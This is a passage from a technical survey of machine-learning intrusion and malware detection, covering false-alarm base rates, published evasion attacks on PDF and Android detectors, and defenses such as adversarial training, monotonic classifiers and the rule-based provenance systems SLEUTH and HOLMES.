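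The calculation can overstate the work because it treats every alarm as a separate job. A single faulty backup script might cause 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and an analyst could dismiss them together. Sorting alarms has since become a research field, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than ten years of work on filtering, ranking and combining them. Still, a typical large company's security center may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false, according to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025). That share is much lower than the 99 percent in the example, presumably because companies turn off detectors that noisy. Some ranking tools use the frequency of events as evidence, and *Cutting the Fuse* points out that these work poorly against intruders who use ordinary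 system commands.

### Spam filters and the case for a narrow scope

Sommer and Paxson used spam filtering as their example of machine learning that works in security. A spam filter trains on large collections of both spam and legitimate mail, so it has a true classification problem and doesn't need a complete description of normal mail. Losing a legitimate message can be harmful, but a piece of spam in the inbox is a small nuisance, so designers can tune the filter to catch obvious spam and let doubtful messages through. They can't tune a detector of new attacks this way, because its purpose is to find the doubtful cases.

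From this they concluded that machine learning is probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than entirely new ones, because examples of known attacks are available for training. This runs against the usual promise of anomaly detection, which is to find new kinds of attack.

They did not rule out machine learning for intrusion detection, but they wanted researchers to choose a narrow target, explain why learning suits it and say why the chosen features should reveal it. As a good example, they cited a detector by Kruegel and colleagues for one class of attacks on web servers, those that send malformed values to a web application. These attacks vary too much for written signatures but share features, such as the unusually long values that overflow a memory buffer. Length is still only correlated with an attack, but the designers could explain the correlation and say when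 it would fail.

In their guidelines, Sommer and Paxson also advise researchers to examine a detector's correct answers, because it may have reached them for the wrong reason. They retell the story of a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but had learned the color of the sky, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day. The advice is sound, though the story may well be a legend. They also suggest using learning mainly to discover which features matter, then building an ordinary detector around those features. A person would then have to understand a correlation before it could trigger an alarm.

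### The same gap in malware classification

IEEE gave the paper a Test of Time award in 2020 (IEEE, 2020). In a press release from Corelight (2020), the network-monitoring company that Sommer and Paxson helped to found, Sommer said that the challenges remained largely the same. That year Smith and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories, extended the argument to malware. Malware classifiers usually label whole files instead of events, and they usually train on both malicious and benign examples, so the closed-world problem does not apply to them in its original form.

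Smith and colleagues use "semantic gap" somewhat differently, to mean the gap between the data that machine-learning researchers use and the questions that malware analysts ask. An analyst wants to know what a program does, for example whether it steals passwords or sets itself to run whenever the computer starts. The common data sets mostly contain features of a file's form, such as counts of byte values, and labels that give only "malicious" or "benign", or the name of a malware family. Training on these data does little to make a classifier learn what programs do.

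Classifiers can still score very well using features of a file's form. A Microsoft dataset of malware contains nine families, so random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time. Two numbers, the size of the file's contents and the address at which they start, are enough to identify the family about 85 percent of the time. In another study, a classifier with only seven features caught 98.6 percent of the malware, with a false-positive rate of 5.7 percent. Its benign examples were programs supplied with Windows, and it had learned to distinguish Microsoft's software from everyone else's.

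Labels can cause the same problem, as Smith and colleagues found when they studied the Windows registry, a database of settings. It includes commands that Windows runs when it starts, which malware can use to keep itself running. The researchers collected about 136,000 distinct entries from a company's computers and 200 from malware that they ran in isolation. At first they labeled entries benign if many computers had them and malicious if the malware had modified them. The classifier had an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a random malicious example would get a higher score than a random benign one 99% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. But checking only whether an entry lacked the words "windows", "system" and "program" gave an AUC of 0.85. Widespread entries mostly belong to the system's own folders, so the classifier had largely learned to tell those folders from others.

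They then labeled every entry that malware had not modified as benign, including the rare ones. The crude test's AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, while the classifier still had an AUC of 0.96. This is encouraging because better labels removed one shortcut without ruining the classifier. They still considered the result optimistic, partly because the data probably did not cover all the ways malware can misuse the entries of legitimate software.

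They proposed to fix this by labeling behavior directly. They define a behavior as an intention together with the low-level steps that carry it out. Different steps can serve the same intention; for example, malware can restart with the computer by copying itself to a particular folder or by changing the registry. Using published reports, they labeled seven malware families with the behaviors of each, then trained classifiers on six families and tested them on the seventh. The better classifier was correct on 57 to 84 percent of the behaviors, depending on the family. It did worse than a rule that predicted whichever behaviors most of the training examples had.

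The experiment covered only seven families, and every file in a family received the same labels, so it can't establish that learning behavior is infeasible. It also couldn't separate behavior from family very well. Of 7,600 features from the winning entry in a contest to classify the same malware, only 70 correlated strongly with any behavior, and some of those may merely identify a family that happens to show the behavior. Larger collections have since appeared, such as *EMBER2024* (2025), which covers more than 3.2 million files with seven types of labels and tags and includes a separate set of evasive malware.

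### Which premises reach labeled classifiers

The argument about outliers applies mainly to anomaly detection, and Sommer and Paxson suggest training on labeled attacks as a remedy. This is only a partial remedy, because a classifier also needs varied examples of normal activity. The one that recognized Microsoft's software had plenty of labeled malware, but its benign examples left out most of the world's harmless programs. The variety of normal activity therefore causes problems for both anomaly detectors and classifiers trained on labeled attacks.

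The base-rate argument applies fully to both because its formula doesn't depend on how a detector reaches its decision. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the problem among the weaknesses of anomaly detectors. But Axelsson doubted that even detectors that follow written policies could reach a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching half of all intrusions.

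Labels narrow the semantic gap but don't close it. "Resembles known password guessing" is more useful to an operator than "unusual", but the operator may still need to find out whether it was an authorized test. Many newer detectors don't offer even that much. In a comparison of nine earlier detectors for provenance graphs, *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) credits only one with an explanation that an analyst can read. Language models can now write such explanations. Microsoft's system in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) produces alerts with a description, the suspected technique, supporting evidence and advice on repair, and suppresses alerts that lack evidence. If the explanation is correct, it supplies much of the step that was missing in 2010.

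The limit on features is the broadest, because it applies to anomaly detectors, labeled classifiers, language models, and human experts who have only the same records.

Sommer and Paxson were less worried about deliberate evasion. Most attackers at the time broke into whatever vulnerable machines they could find, and few had reason to study a particular victim's detector. Sommer and Paxson also thought exploiting the details of a learned model would take considerable time and skill. The difficulty depends partly on what the model has learned, since an attacker can change a program's file size far more easily than what the program has to do.

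## From 2013: how learned correlations make a decision boundary exploitable

Whether an attacker can exploit a detector depends on which changes leave the attack working and what those changes do to the label. Let $x$ be the recorded events of some activity, $f(x)$ the label that the detector gives them, and $T$ the set of semantics-preserving changes. A detector that tracked the effect of events would satisfy

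$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

because each $t$ leaves the effect as it was. The decision boundary is exploitable when $f(x)$ is malicious and some $t$ in $T$ makes $f(t(x))$ benign.

A detector can meet the condition without tracking effects. For example, a program that labels everything malicious meets it but is useless. However, a single pair $x$ and $t(x)$ with different labels proves that the detector responds to something other than the effect.

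Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, use a weaker, one-way condition. They write $P \preceq_M P'$ if an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with the changes in a threat model $M$. With features $\phi$, a score $f$ and an alarm threshold $\tau$, a detector is robust if

$$P \preceq_M P' \ \text{ and } \ f(\phi(P)) \geq \tau \ \Longrightarrow\ f(\phi(P')) \geq \tau$$

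This definition allows a change to make a harmless program look suspicious, but not to make a detected attack look benign. If the attacker can undo every change, the two conditions are equivalent, because the classifier must flag both versions of a program or neither. But attackers can often add things more easily than they can remove them, and some defenses rely on that difference.

### A linear example

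Suppose a detector computes the score

$$s = 3a + 2b - 0.5r$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the activity shows traits A and B and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ is the number of ordinary file reads. The detector raises an alarm at 3 or more. An attack with both traits and no file reads scores 5. Adding four irrelevant reads lowers the score to 3, which still raises an alarm. A fifth lowers it to 2.5, so the detector no longer raises an alarm, even though the attack still does the same thing.

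Training can give file reads a weight of −0.5 for a good statistical reason. Perhaps most of the benign examples came from office programs and backup jobs, which read many files, and the attacks came from short laboratory recordings. A negative weight then fits the data better and may prevent false alarms. A backup job with trait A and 20 file reads scores −7, but without the negative weight it would score 3 and raise an alarm.

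The training data contains no attack that reads files only to lower its score, because nobody had a reason to do that before the detector existed. So the data can't show that the correlation will fail when someone exploits it.

The attacker could also lower the score by replacing a trait that the detector associates with attacks, instead of padding the attack with one that it associates with benign activity. If another action, A′, achieves the same result as trait A but has no weight, an attack that uses A′ instead of A scores only 2.

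### The gradient attack on PDF detectors

Spammers used a form of padding long before 2013. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces it to Lowd and Meek, who showed that adding a few "good words" from legitimate email could get spam past a filter. Such words are easy to find when the filter is linear, because its weights are the same for every message. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, extended the search to more complicated classifiers, including neural networks.

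The method uses the gradient of the score, which shows how fast the score changes as each feature changes. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. In the toy example it is (3, 2, −0.5), so the score falls if the attacker removes A, removes B or adds reads. If the attack needs both traits, the attacker can lower the score only by adding reads.

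Biggio and colleagues tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files. These detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe the objects inside a document. Removing an object can easily corrupt a PDF, but adding one is simple, so the researchers allowed the counts only to rise. If $x^0$ is the original file's feature vector and $g$ is the detector's score, the attack looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^0 \leq x, \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max}$$

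where $d$ is the number of added keywords and $d_{\max}$ is the most that the attacker may add.

The data were 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 benign files from the web. The researchers split them at random into training and test halves, repeated this five times, and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the benign files. With 5 to 10 added keywords, the attack almost always got past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two classes with a flat boundary. It usually added the same keyword repeatedly, one found mainly in legitimate documents.

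They also simulated an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its weights. This attacker trained a substitute on only 100 files labeled by the real detector, then attacked the substitute. The results were only slightly worse for the attacker, and were similar when the substitute learned from the files' true labels, so the attacker hardly needed the detector's labels.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their score was nearly flat in many places, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulls the search toward known benign files $x_i$:

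$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The function $k$ is largest when $x$ is close to $x_i$, $h$ sets how far the pull reaches, and $\lambda$ sets how strong it is. With this "mimicry" term, the search evaded networks that it had previously failed to evade. Much of the networks' apparent strength had come from a weakness in the first attack.

An attack doesn't always need to resemble normal activity, though. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the search without the mimicry term changed a 3 until a classifier read it as a 7. The image barely looked like a 7, but it had become different enough from the 3s in the training data. A classifier must label even inputs unlike anything it was trained on, and training does little to determine which label they get. Biggio and colleagues suggested drawing the boundary more tightly around the benign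 examples, which would force attackers to actually imitate benign activity but would probably cause more false alarms.

The experiment used keyword counts rather than actual files, though the researchers considered it straightforward to build files with matching counts. Other work tested attacks on actual products and files. According to Herzog and colleagues, Liang and colleagues evaded Chrome's then-current phishing-page classifier by inserting features associated with benign pages. Šrndić and Laskov added content to malicious PDFs, which lowered their scores on a detector called PDFRate from nearly 100 percent to a median of about 33 percent.

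### From feature vectors to working programs

An attacker can change a detector's feature vector only indirectly, by changing the program, file or network traffic from which the detector computes it. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of these real objects the problem space and distinguish it from the feature space, where the gradient search takes place.

Turning a chosen feature vector back into a real input is often difficult because some combinations of features match no possible input. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, give the example of a search that adds an object to a PDF while making the file smaller. The resulting feature vector may evade the detector, but the attacker may be unable to create a PDF with those features.

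Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that a real attack must meet. They apply to the toy example as follows:

| Constraint | What it requires | The five added file reads |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker has a way to make the change | The attacker must control a program that can read files |
| Preserved semantics | The attack still passes a chosen set of tests | The reads must not crash the attack or delay it too long |
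| Plausibility | The result looks genuine to a person | Five reads of one file within a millisecond may look odd |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives any cleaning of the data | If the detector merges repeated reads, five count as one and the score is 4.5 |

A change may also add features the attacker doesn't want, called side-effect features. Suppose a program must open each file before reading it, and the detector adds 0.2 to the score for every opening. Each added read now lowers the score by 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the attacker needs seven reads instead of five. If an opening adds 0.5, no number of reads will help. In symbols, the attacker wants the features $x + \delta$ but gets $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ contains the side effects.

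The paper proves two conditions that link the spaces. A successful attack in the problem space requires a successful one in the feature space, provided that the feature-space search respects the limits on real objects. A successful attack in the feature space guarantees one in the problem space if the attacker can also produce every permitted change of features exactly. Attackers rarely have such control, so a feature-space attack alone doesn't establish a real threat. The first condition is useful to defenders because if they can prove that no permitted change of features evades the detector, they don't need to examine every possible program.

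Pierazzi and colleagues then built a problem-space attack on DREBIN, a linear detector for Android apps. DREBIN examines an app without running it and records features such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. The attack copied pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones in a way that kept the copied code from running. The malicious apps behaved as before, but DREBIN recorded the features of the copied code.

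The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set. For every detected app that the software could process without an error, the attack produced a version that DREBIN labeled benign, usually in less than 100 seconds. The researchers then checked the altered apps by installing and starting them on a simulated phone. This check would reveal serious damage but couldn't exercise every function.

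The attack also succeeded every time against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. Sec-SVM did force more changes, but a single piece of copied code can contain many features, so the number of changed features was a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

This trick would not work on a detector that uses events, because code that never runs produces no events. The attacker would have to perform the added actions, which takes time and may have side effects, though this may not be much of an obstacle for common actions such as file reads.

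### The practicality objection for network detectors

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that much of the research on attacking network detectors assumes access that real attackers lack. Some attacks require complete knowledge of the model. Others submit many variants and observe the score or label of each, but an outsider can't see either, because a network detector sends its alarms to the network's operators.

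The changes are also difficult to make. To alter the feature "largest packet", an attacker has to send a larger packet, which may also change the total volume and the average packet size. The altered traffic must still carry out the attack, and the change must still be present after the features are calculated and after any later rescaling.

Without access to the detector's output, an attacker can vary the traffic blindly, with inconsistent results, or train a substitute on similar data and hope that whatever fools it will also fool the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy consider these the most practical options. They also point out that most studies attack a model that never changes, whereas many organizations keep retraining theirs. In their experiments, continuous retraining made gradient-based attacks less effective even when the training data contained no adversarial examples. They quote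 a group of researchers from industry and universities who concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients" after looking for an actual attacker using such methods and finding none.

This is a good reason to distrust high attack success rates measured with full access to a network detector. It is a weaker reason for malware detectors, since an attacker can often get a copy of a commercial product and test files against it privately. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed full knowledge on principle, because a defense that works only while its design stays secret may fail suddenly.

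Retraining also seems to help mainly against an attacker whose information is out of date. Herzog and colleagues updated Android malware detectors every month on new apps, none of them altered to evade detection. An attacker with access to the current model still evaded every non-monotonic baseline detector at least 95.7 percent of the time, except RAMDA, which it evaded 64.4 percent of the time. A network attacker would rarely have such access, and these were malware detectors, but the result suggests that new data can move the decision boundary without removing the correlations behind it.

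An attacker can also benefit from a bad correlation without computing a gradient. An intruder who rents a cheaper server outside the address range that a detector has learned to associate with attacks will evade it by accident. If the operator noticed the attack at all, they would see an ordinary miss. A search for attackers who compute gradients would miss this case.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defense is to generate evasive versions of known attacks, label them malicious and train on them. Tong and colleagues use a common form of this method, adversarial training. They start with an ordinary classifier, modify every malicious example in the training data to try to evade it, add the successful evasions to that data and retrain. They repeat this until they find no new evasions or reach a set number of rounds.

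This protects against the changes that the attack generates but guarantees nothing about others. In the toy example, suppose the defender adds attacks with up to 20 irrelevant reads to the training data. Training might reduce the weight on reads from −0.5 to −0.1. An attack with 20 reads now scores 3 and raises an alarm, so the classifier gets every training example right. But an attack with 21 reads scores 2.9, which is too low to raise an alarm.

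Tong and colleagues tested whether training a detector against feature-space attacks protects it from real attacks. They used four PDF detectors, two based on a document's structure (the paths that connect its objects) and two based on its content and metadata. The main test was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF, then runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious.

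Feature-space training worked for the content-based detectors but not for the structure-based ones. Training against EvadeML protected the detectors from EvadeML but left them vulnerable to other real attacks. A defender who trains against a single attack tool may therefore get good results in tests with that tool but learn little about how the detector will handle others.

Gimenez and colleagues compared several defenses for Windows malware detectors, giving each one 1,033 adversarial examples to learn from. They then ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on malware that the detectors had identified correctly. Adversarial training stopped about 95 percent of the evasions without reducing accuracy on unmodified files, a large gain for a method that needs no knowledge of what the features mean. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, resisted 81 percent without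 adversarial training. But the training and test attacks came from the same software package, so the result may not hold for an attacker with different tools.

Herzog and colleagues added attacked apps to the monthly retraining with correct labels, as if analysts had examined them. Some detectors became much harder to evade. The attack's success rate against DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 100 to 26 percent. DREBIN remained completely vulnerable, perhaps because retraining can adjust a purely linear score in only a few ways.

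### Features that the attack cannot do without

Tong and colleagues improved the structure-based detectors by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the attack. For example, removing the JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF may stop its code from running. During adversarial training, they didn't let the simulated attacker change these features. The structure-based detectors then became robust to the real attack, and the protection extended to several other real attacks, including some that changed the conserved features.

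Standard statistical methods failed to identify the conserved features. This makes sense because those methods measure how well a feature predicts the label. In the toy example, trait A has the larger weight, but the attack might depend on B and not A. To find out, someone has to remove each trait and test whether the attack still works, because a table of features and labels doesn't contain that information.

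Gimenez and colleagues selected by hand 40 such features that would be hard to alter without a program's source code, including the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. With a common set of several thousand features, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a file the label of the most similar training files, failed against at least one attack for every malware sample. With the 40 features, it resisted every attack for 93.5 percent of samples. The random forest improved from 81 to 98.5 percent, while its AUC on ordinary files fell only from 0.962 to 0.946.

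So the choice of features can matter more than the choice of algorithm. But these 40 features are hard to change only for an attacker without the source code, such as someone who rents the malware, and not for the malware's author. The words "on their own" also matter in the definition of a conserved feature, because an attacker who can't simply remove a feature may still be able to replace it.

### Monotonic classifiers

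A monotonic classifier never lowers its score when a feature increases. As *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines the property, which Incer and colleagues proposed for malware detection,

$$x \leq x' \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x) \leq f(x')$$

where $x \leq x'$ means that no feature is smaller in $x'$ than in $x$. If every feature counts something and the attacker can only add, the attacker can't turn a detected attack into a benign one. This is a mathematical guarantee, so it holds for any amount of padding and even if the attacker knows every weight.

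The toy detector becomes monotonic if it ignores file reads. The table compares it with the original and with a third version that also treats A and its equivalent A′ as the same trait. An alarm still requires a score of 3:

| Activity | Original: $3a + 2b - 0.5r$ | Monotonic: $3a + 2b$ | Monotonic with merged traits: $3(a + a') + 2b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with A and B | 5, alarm | 5, alarm | 5, alarm |
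| The same attack with five irrelevant reads | 2.5, no alarm | 5, alarm | 5, alarm |
| The attack with A′ in place of A | 2, no alarm | 2, no alarm | 5, alarm |
| Harmless backup job with A and 20 reads | −7, no alarm | 3, false alarm | 3, false alarm |

Monotonicity stops the padding but not the replacement, because replacement reduces a feature's value. Monotonicity also causes a false alarm about the backup job, since file reads can no longer count as evidence that something is harmless.

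The guarantee also depends on the features. Suppose a detector uses the share of events that look suspicious. If two of an attack's four events look suspicious, the share is 50 percent. Adding 16 harmless events lowers the share to 10 percent, so a monotonic classifier may lower its score even though the attacker has only added activity. Averages have the same weakness, including those that some detectors use to summarize a provenance graph.

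Gimenez and colleagues found this problem with the common feature set, which contains proportions of this kind. A monotonic neural network resisted only 71.5 percent of the attacks, while an ordinary network resisted 82 percent. With the 40 chosen features, the monotonic network resisted every attack, but its AUC was only 0.69, much closer to guessing than to useful detection.

The main argument against monotonic classifiers has been that they are less accurate. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports that monotonicity reduced the detection rate in Incer and colleagues' work by 13 percent. The paper proposes a narrower property, which requires only that insertions can't make a malicious PDF look benign. Insertions can still lower the scores of benign files.

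Herzog and colleagues reduced the cost by changing how a detector combines its evidence. A linear detector adds up the contributions of all features, so many small benign contributions can cancel a large malicious one. Their system, MalSets, instead converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. If $S$ is the app's set of features and $o$ is whatever the attacker adds, the combined list is

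$$r(S \cup o) = \max\big(r(S),\, r(o)\big) \geq r(S)$$

with the maximum taken position by position. Added features can raise these values but never lower them. The last step is a weighted sum with no negative weights, so the final score can't fall either.

This last restriction is essential. In a version without it, the strongest attack could still raise values that the final step counted as benign, and it succeeded 96.5 percent of the time.

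MalSets also handles features that did not occur in its training data, because its general text encoder turns any string into numbers. Most Android detectors use a fixed list of strings and ignore the rest, but in this data 85 percent of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. The extra strings also help a monotonic detector, which must score a benign app at least as high as a malicious one if the benign app contains all of the malicious app's features. Herzog and colleagues counted this problem in 32 percent of the malware with the usual list of 10,000 strings, but in only 3 percent with all strings.

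They tested the system on 224,965 apps from Google Play, training on data from 2021 and reporting results for July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. MonoGBT is an earlier monotonic detector built from decision trees.

| Detector | F1 without attacks | Success of the strongest attack | F1 when attacked apps enter retraining |
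|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30.5% | 100% | 0% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% |
| MalSets design without the monotonic last step | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
| MonoGBT | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

MalSets has an F1 score about a fifth lower than the same design without the restriction. It still did better on unmodified apps than ten of the twelve existing detectors, and it did best of all when every malicious app had been modified to evade detection. An organization that expects few deliberate evasions might reasonably prefer the unrestricted version. The researchers used stored feature data to calculate the effect of adding up to 100 pieces of benign code, instead of building each modified app, but the guarantee against additions doesn't depend on that shortcut.

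A monotonic detector still doesn't track effects. An irrelevant action can raise its score and turn a harmless program into a false alarm, so it meets only the one-way condition. Pierazzi and colleagues also wondered whether an attacker could start from a benign app and add just enough malicious code to carry out the attack. Monotonicity wouldn't prevent this, because it protects only against attacks that the detector has recognized in some smaller form.

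### Replacing one action with another

The third column of the toy table stops the replacement because somebody knew that A and A′ do the same job. Gimenez and colleagues try to learn such equivalences from examples. In their illustration, an attacker replaces one Windows function for creating files with a similar one. The first function's count falls by one and the second's rises by one, so neither count is safe for a monotonic classifier, but their sum doesn't change.

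The ERDALT system begins with a linear step $L$ that combines the original features into new ones. Each known type of change shifts the original features by some vector $\delta$. Training pushes $L$ toward satisfying $L(\delta) \geq 0$ for all of these vectors, so that no known change lowers any of the new features. A monotonic classifier then takes the new features as input.

If an attacker applies several known changes in a row, the total effect is

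$$L(\phi(P')) - L(\phi(P)) = \sum_i L(\delta_i) \geq 0$$

The score therefore can't fall, no matter how many of the changes the attacker combines. In the toy example, replacing A with A′ changes the counts of A and A′ by $(-1, +1)$, so their sum stays the same.

ERDALT resisted 96 percent of the attacks, with an AUC of 0.93. The monotonic network without the linear step resisted 71.5 percent, with an AUC of 0.874, so most of the improvement came from finding better features. Adversarial training gave similar protection, and combining it with ERDALT stopped every attack in the test but reduced the AUC to 0.855.

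Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier with suitable features. One suitable feature is the robust detector's own verdict, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, so the theorem guarantees that suitable features exist but doesn't make them easy to find.

ERDALT's guarantee requires a complete, finite list of the ways an attacker's changes can alter the features. If the attacker finds a third action, A″, that does the same job but isn't on the list, the toy attack scores 2 again. Herzog and colleagues also leave open how to protect a detector from an attacker who removes malicious features without breaking the malware. A text encoder might help by giving similar function names similar numbers, but names are an unreliable guide to what functions do. Recognizing that A″ belongs with A requires knowing what both actions do to the system.

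## From 2017: rules and knowledge graphs that state what events mean

A person who knows that two actions serve the same purpose can write this into a detector as a rule. From 2017, several research systems applied such rules to provenance graphs. The rules state what kind of change an event makes, where its data came from and what part it could play in an attack.

### Three meanings of "semantic"

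Researchers call many kinds of log analysis "semantic". The word can refer to what a record's fields mean, how the things in the record are related, or what role an event has in an attack.

A common schema defines what each field means. Converting logs to one takes work because systems record events in different formats, as *Reproducibility in Event-Log Research* (Khan, Parkinson and Roopak, 2026) shows. Windows records a change of file permissions as a list of labeled fields, with "John" next to "Account Name". A Linux login service records a failed login as a short sentence, in which the account name always follows the word "user". A program can convert both records to the same form, with a time stamp, an event type and a set of named values.

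A schema also makes it easier to link events. Khan and colleagues give the example of five Windows events logged when someone creates an account and soon deletes it, a common way to hide an attack. The events contain 17 distinct values and share seven of them, so a program can group the events. But an administrator who sets up a test account and then removes it could produce the same kinds of events.

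An ontology defines kinds of things and the relations between them, and a knowledge graph stores particular facts in those terms. The graph might record that `/etc/shadow` is a credential file and that reading credential files is a step in stealing passwords. A rule can then refer to credential files in general instead of listing their names.

Many systems take such relations from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques published by the organization MITRE. But *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors for single computers reason about time and evidence, concludes that ATT&CK and similar resources serve mainly as shared vocabularies. The threat information that organizations exchange also rarely describes behavior. *KnowHow* (2025) cites a study of STIX, a standard format for exchanging this information, in which almost 95 percent of the objects contained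 only indicators such as addresses and file names, and fewer than 0.1 percent described behavior.

To determine whether a particular read of `/etc/shadow` is part of an attack, a detector needs rules that connect the read with earlier events on the same machine. Schemas and catalogs are not enough to determine this.

### Tags that travel with data

*SLEUTH*, first presented in 2017, looks for events for which an attacker would have both a motive and a means. The motive is one of three goals common in serious intrusions: running the attacker's own code, changing important files, or stealing confidential data. The means is a path by which an untrusted source could have influenced the event.

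SLEUTH attaches tags to the processes, files and connections in a provenance graph. A trust tag has three levels: unknown, benign, and benign with a verified source. A confidentiality tag has four: public, private, sensitive and secret. When data moves, the tags move with it. By default, an output gets the lowest trust $t$ and the highest confidentiality $c$ of its inputs:

$$t(\text{output}) = \min_i\, t(\text{input}_i), \qquad c(\text{output}) = \max_i\, c(\text{input}_i)$$

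A process has separate trust tags for its code and its data, because a browser showing a strange web page contains untrusted data but still runs trusted code. Four policies then raise alarms:

- A process loads or runs code that is less trusted than its own.
- A process changes a file that is more trusted than the process's code.
- A process with untrusted code makes a file or a region of memory executable.
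- A process with untrusted code and sensitive data writes to the network.

The researchers tested SLEUTH in an exercise run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Professional attackers carried out eight campaigns on Windows, Linux and FreeBSD machines while ordinary work continued, producing about 73 million events over 358 hours. The researchers knew only the attackers' broad aims. SLEUTH correctly identified 174 of the programs, files and connections that mattered in the attacks and missed two. It had discarded those two because nobody had listed them as sensitive, and it found them after they were added to the list.

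### An intrusion in five events

*HOLMES*, by five of the same researchers, also assigns each suspicious event to a stage of an attack, such as gaining entry or searching the machine. Each rule applies to a family of events and may set conditions on the process, file or connection involved. Most rules also require an earlier suspicious step connected to the new event by a flow of information.

The table follows an invented intrusion through both systems:

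| Event | SLEUTH | HOLMES |
|---|---|---|
| A browser receives data from an unknown address | The browser's data becomes untrusted | Untrusted read: initial compromise, low severity |
| The browser saves the data as a program file | The file becomes untrusted | No match |
| A trusted program runs the file as process P | Alarm: untrusted code; P's code is untrusted | Untrusted program: initial compromise, critical |
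| P reads a file of passwords | P's data becomes secret | Sensitive read: reconnaissance, medium |
| P sends data to the unknown address | Alarm: data leak | Contact with an outside server: foothold, low; sensitive leak: mission complete, high |

The fourth event matches HOLMES's rule because P came from an untrusted download. The rule would not apply to a program that read the same password file but had no connection to the download.

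HOLMES then calculates a score for each connected group of matches. For each stage $i$, it takes the most severe match and converts it to a number $S_i$: 10 for critical, 8 for high, 6 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for no match. It multiplies the seven stages together, with slightly larger exponents for later ones:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{7} S_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{10+i}{10}$$

The five events cover stages 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the score is $10^{1.1} \times 2^{1.2} \times 6^{1.4} \times 8^{1.6}$, or about 9,900. A browser that only reads from an unknown address scores about 2.

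The researchers first ran HOLMES on recordings of nine attack scenarios from DARPA exercises. The lowest attack score was 608, for an incomplete attack that did no harm, and the highest score for benign activity was 338. They used these scores to choose the threshold, so the clean separation is weak evidence by itself. A two-week live test was more demanding, because they fixed every setting before the attacks and did not know what the attackers planned. They observed no missed attacks but some false alarms. The live threshold was 1,378, partly because HOLMES now also counted movement between machines. At that threshold, it would not have reported the incomplete attack from the recordings.

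### Why padding leaves the alarm in place

Suppose process P also reads 1,000 ordinary documents. Each irrelevant read lowered the toy linear detector's score by 0.5, but the reads have no such effect here. P's code remains untrusted, and its data remains secret because SLEUTH keeps the highest confidentiality level. The documents match no HOLMES rule, so the score stays at about 9,900.

In logical terms, let $R$ be the rules, $E$ the recorded events and $a$ the alarm. If the rules contain only positive conditions, then for any additional events $E'$

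$$R \cup E \vdash a \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R \cup E \cup E' \vdash a$$

where $\vdash$ means that the alarm follows from what is on the left. Every step in the original derivation is still available, so the attacker can't cancel the alarm by adding activity. A monotonic classifier has the same one-way protection, but its features may be mere counts of strings. In the rules, each step describes where data came from and where it could have gone.

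Rules can also cover some cases where an attacker replaces one action with another. HOLMES puts the system calls `read`, `pread`, `readv` and `preadv` into one family, so switching between them changes nothing. If the attacker unpacks or compiles a downloaded file before running it, SLEUTH still treats the result as untrusted.

The protection disappears if a rule depends on something not happening. Heinzl and Nissl give the example of a rule that reports a privileged process if nobody has logged in during the previous five minutes, so one extra login cancels the alarm. Rules that depend on an exact count have the same weakness.

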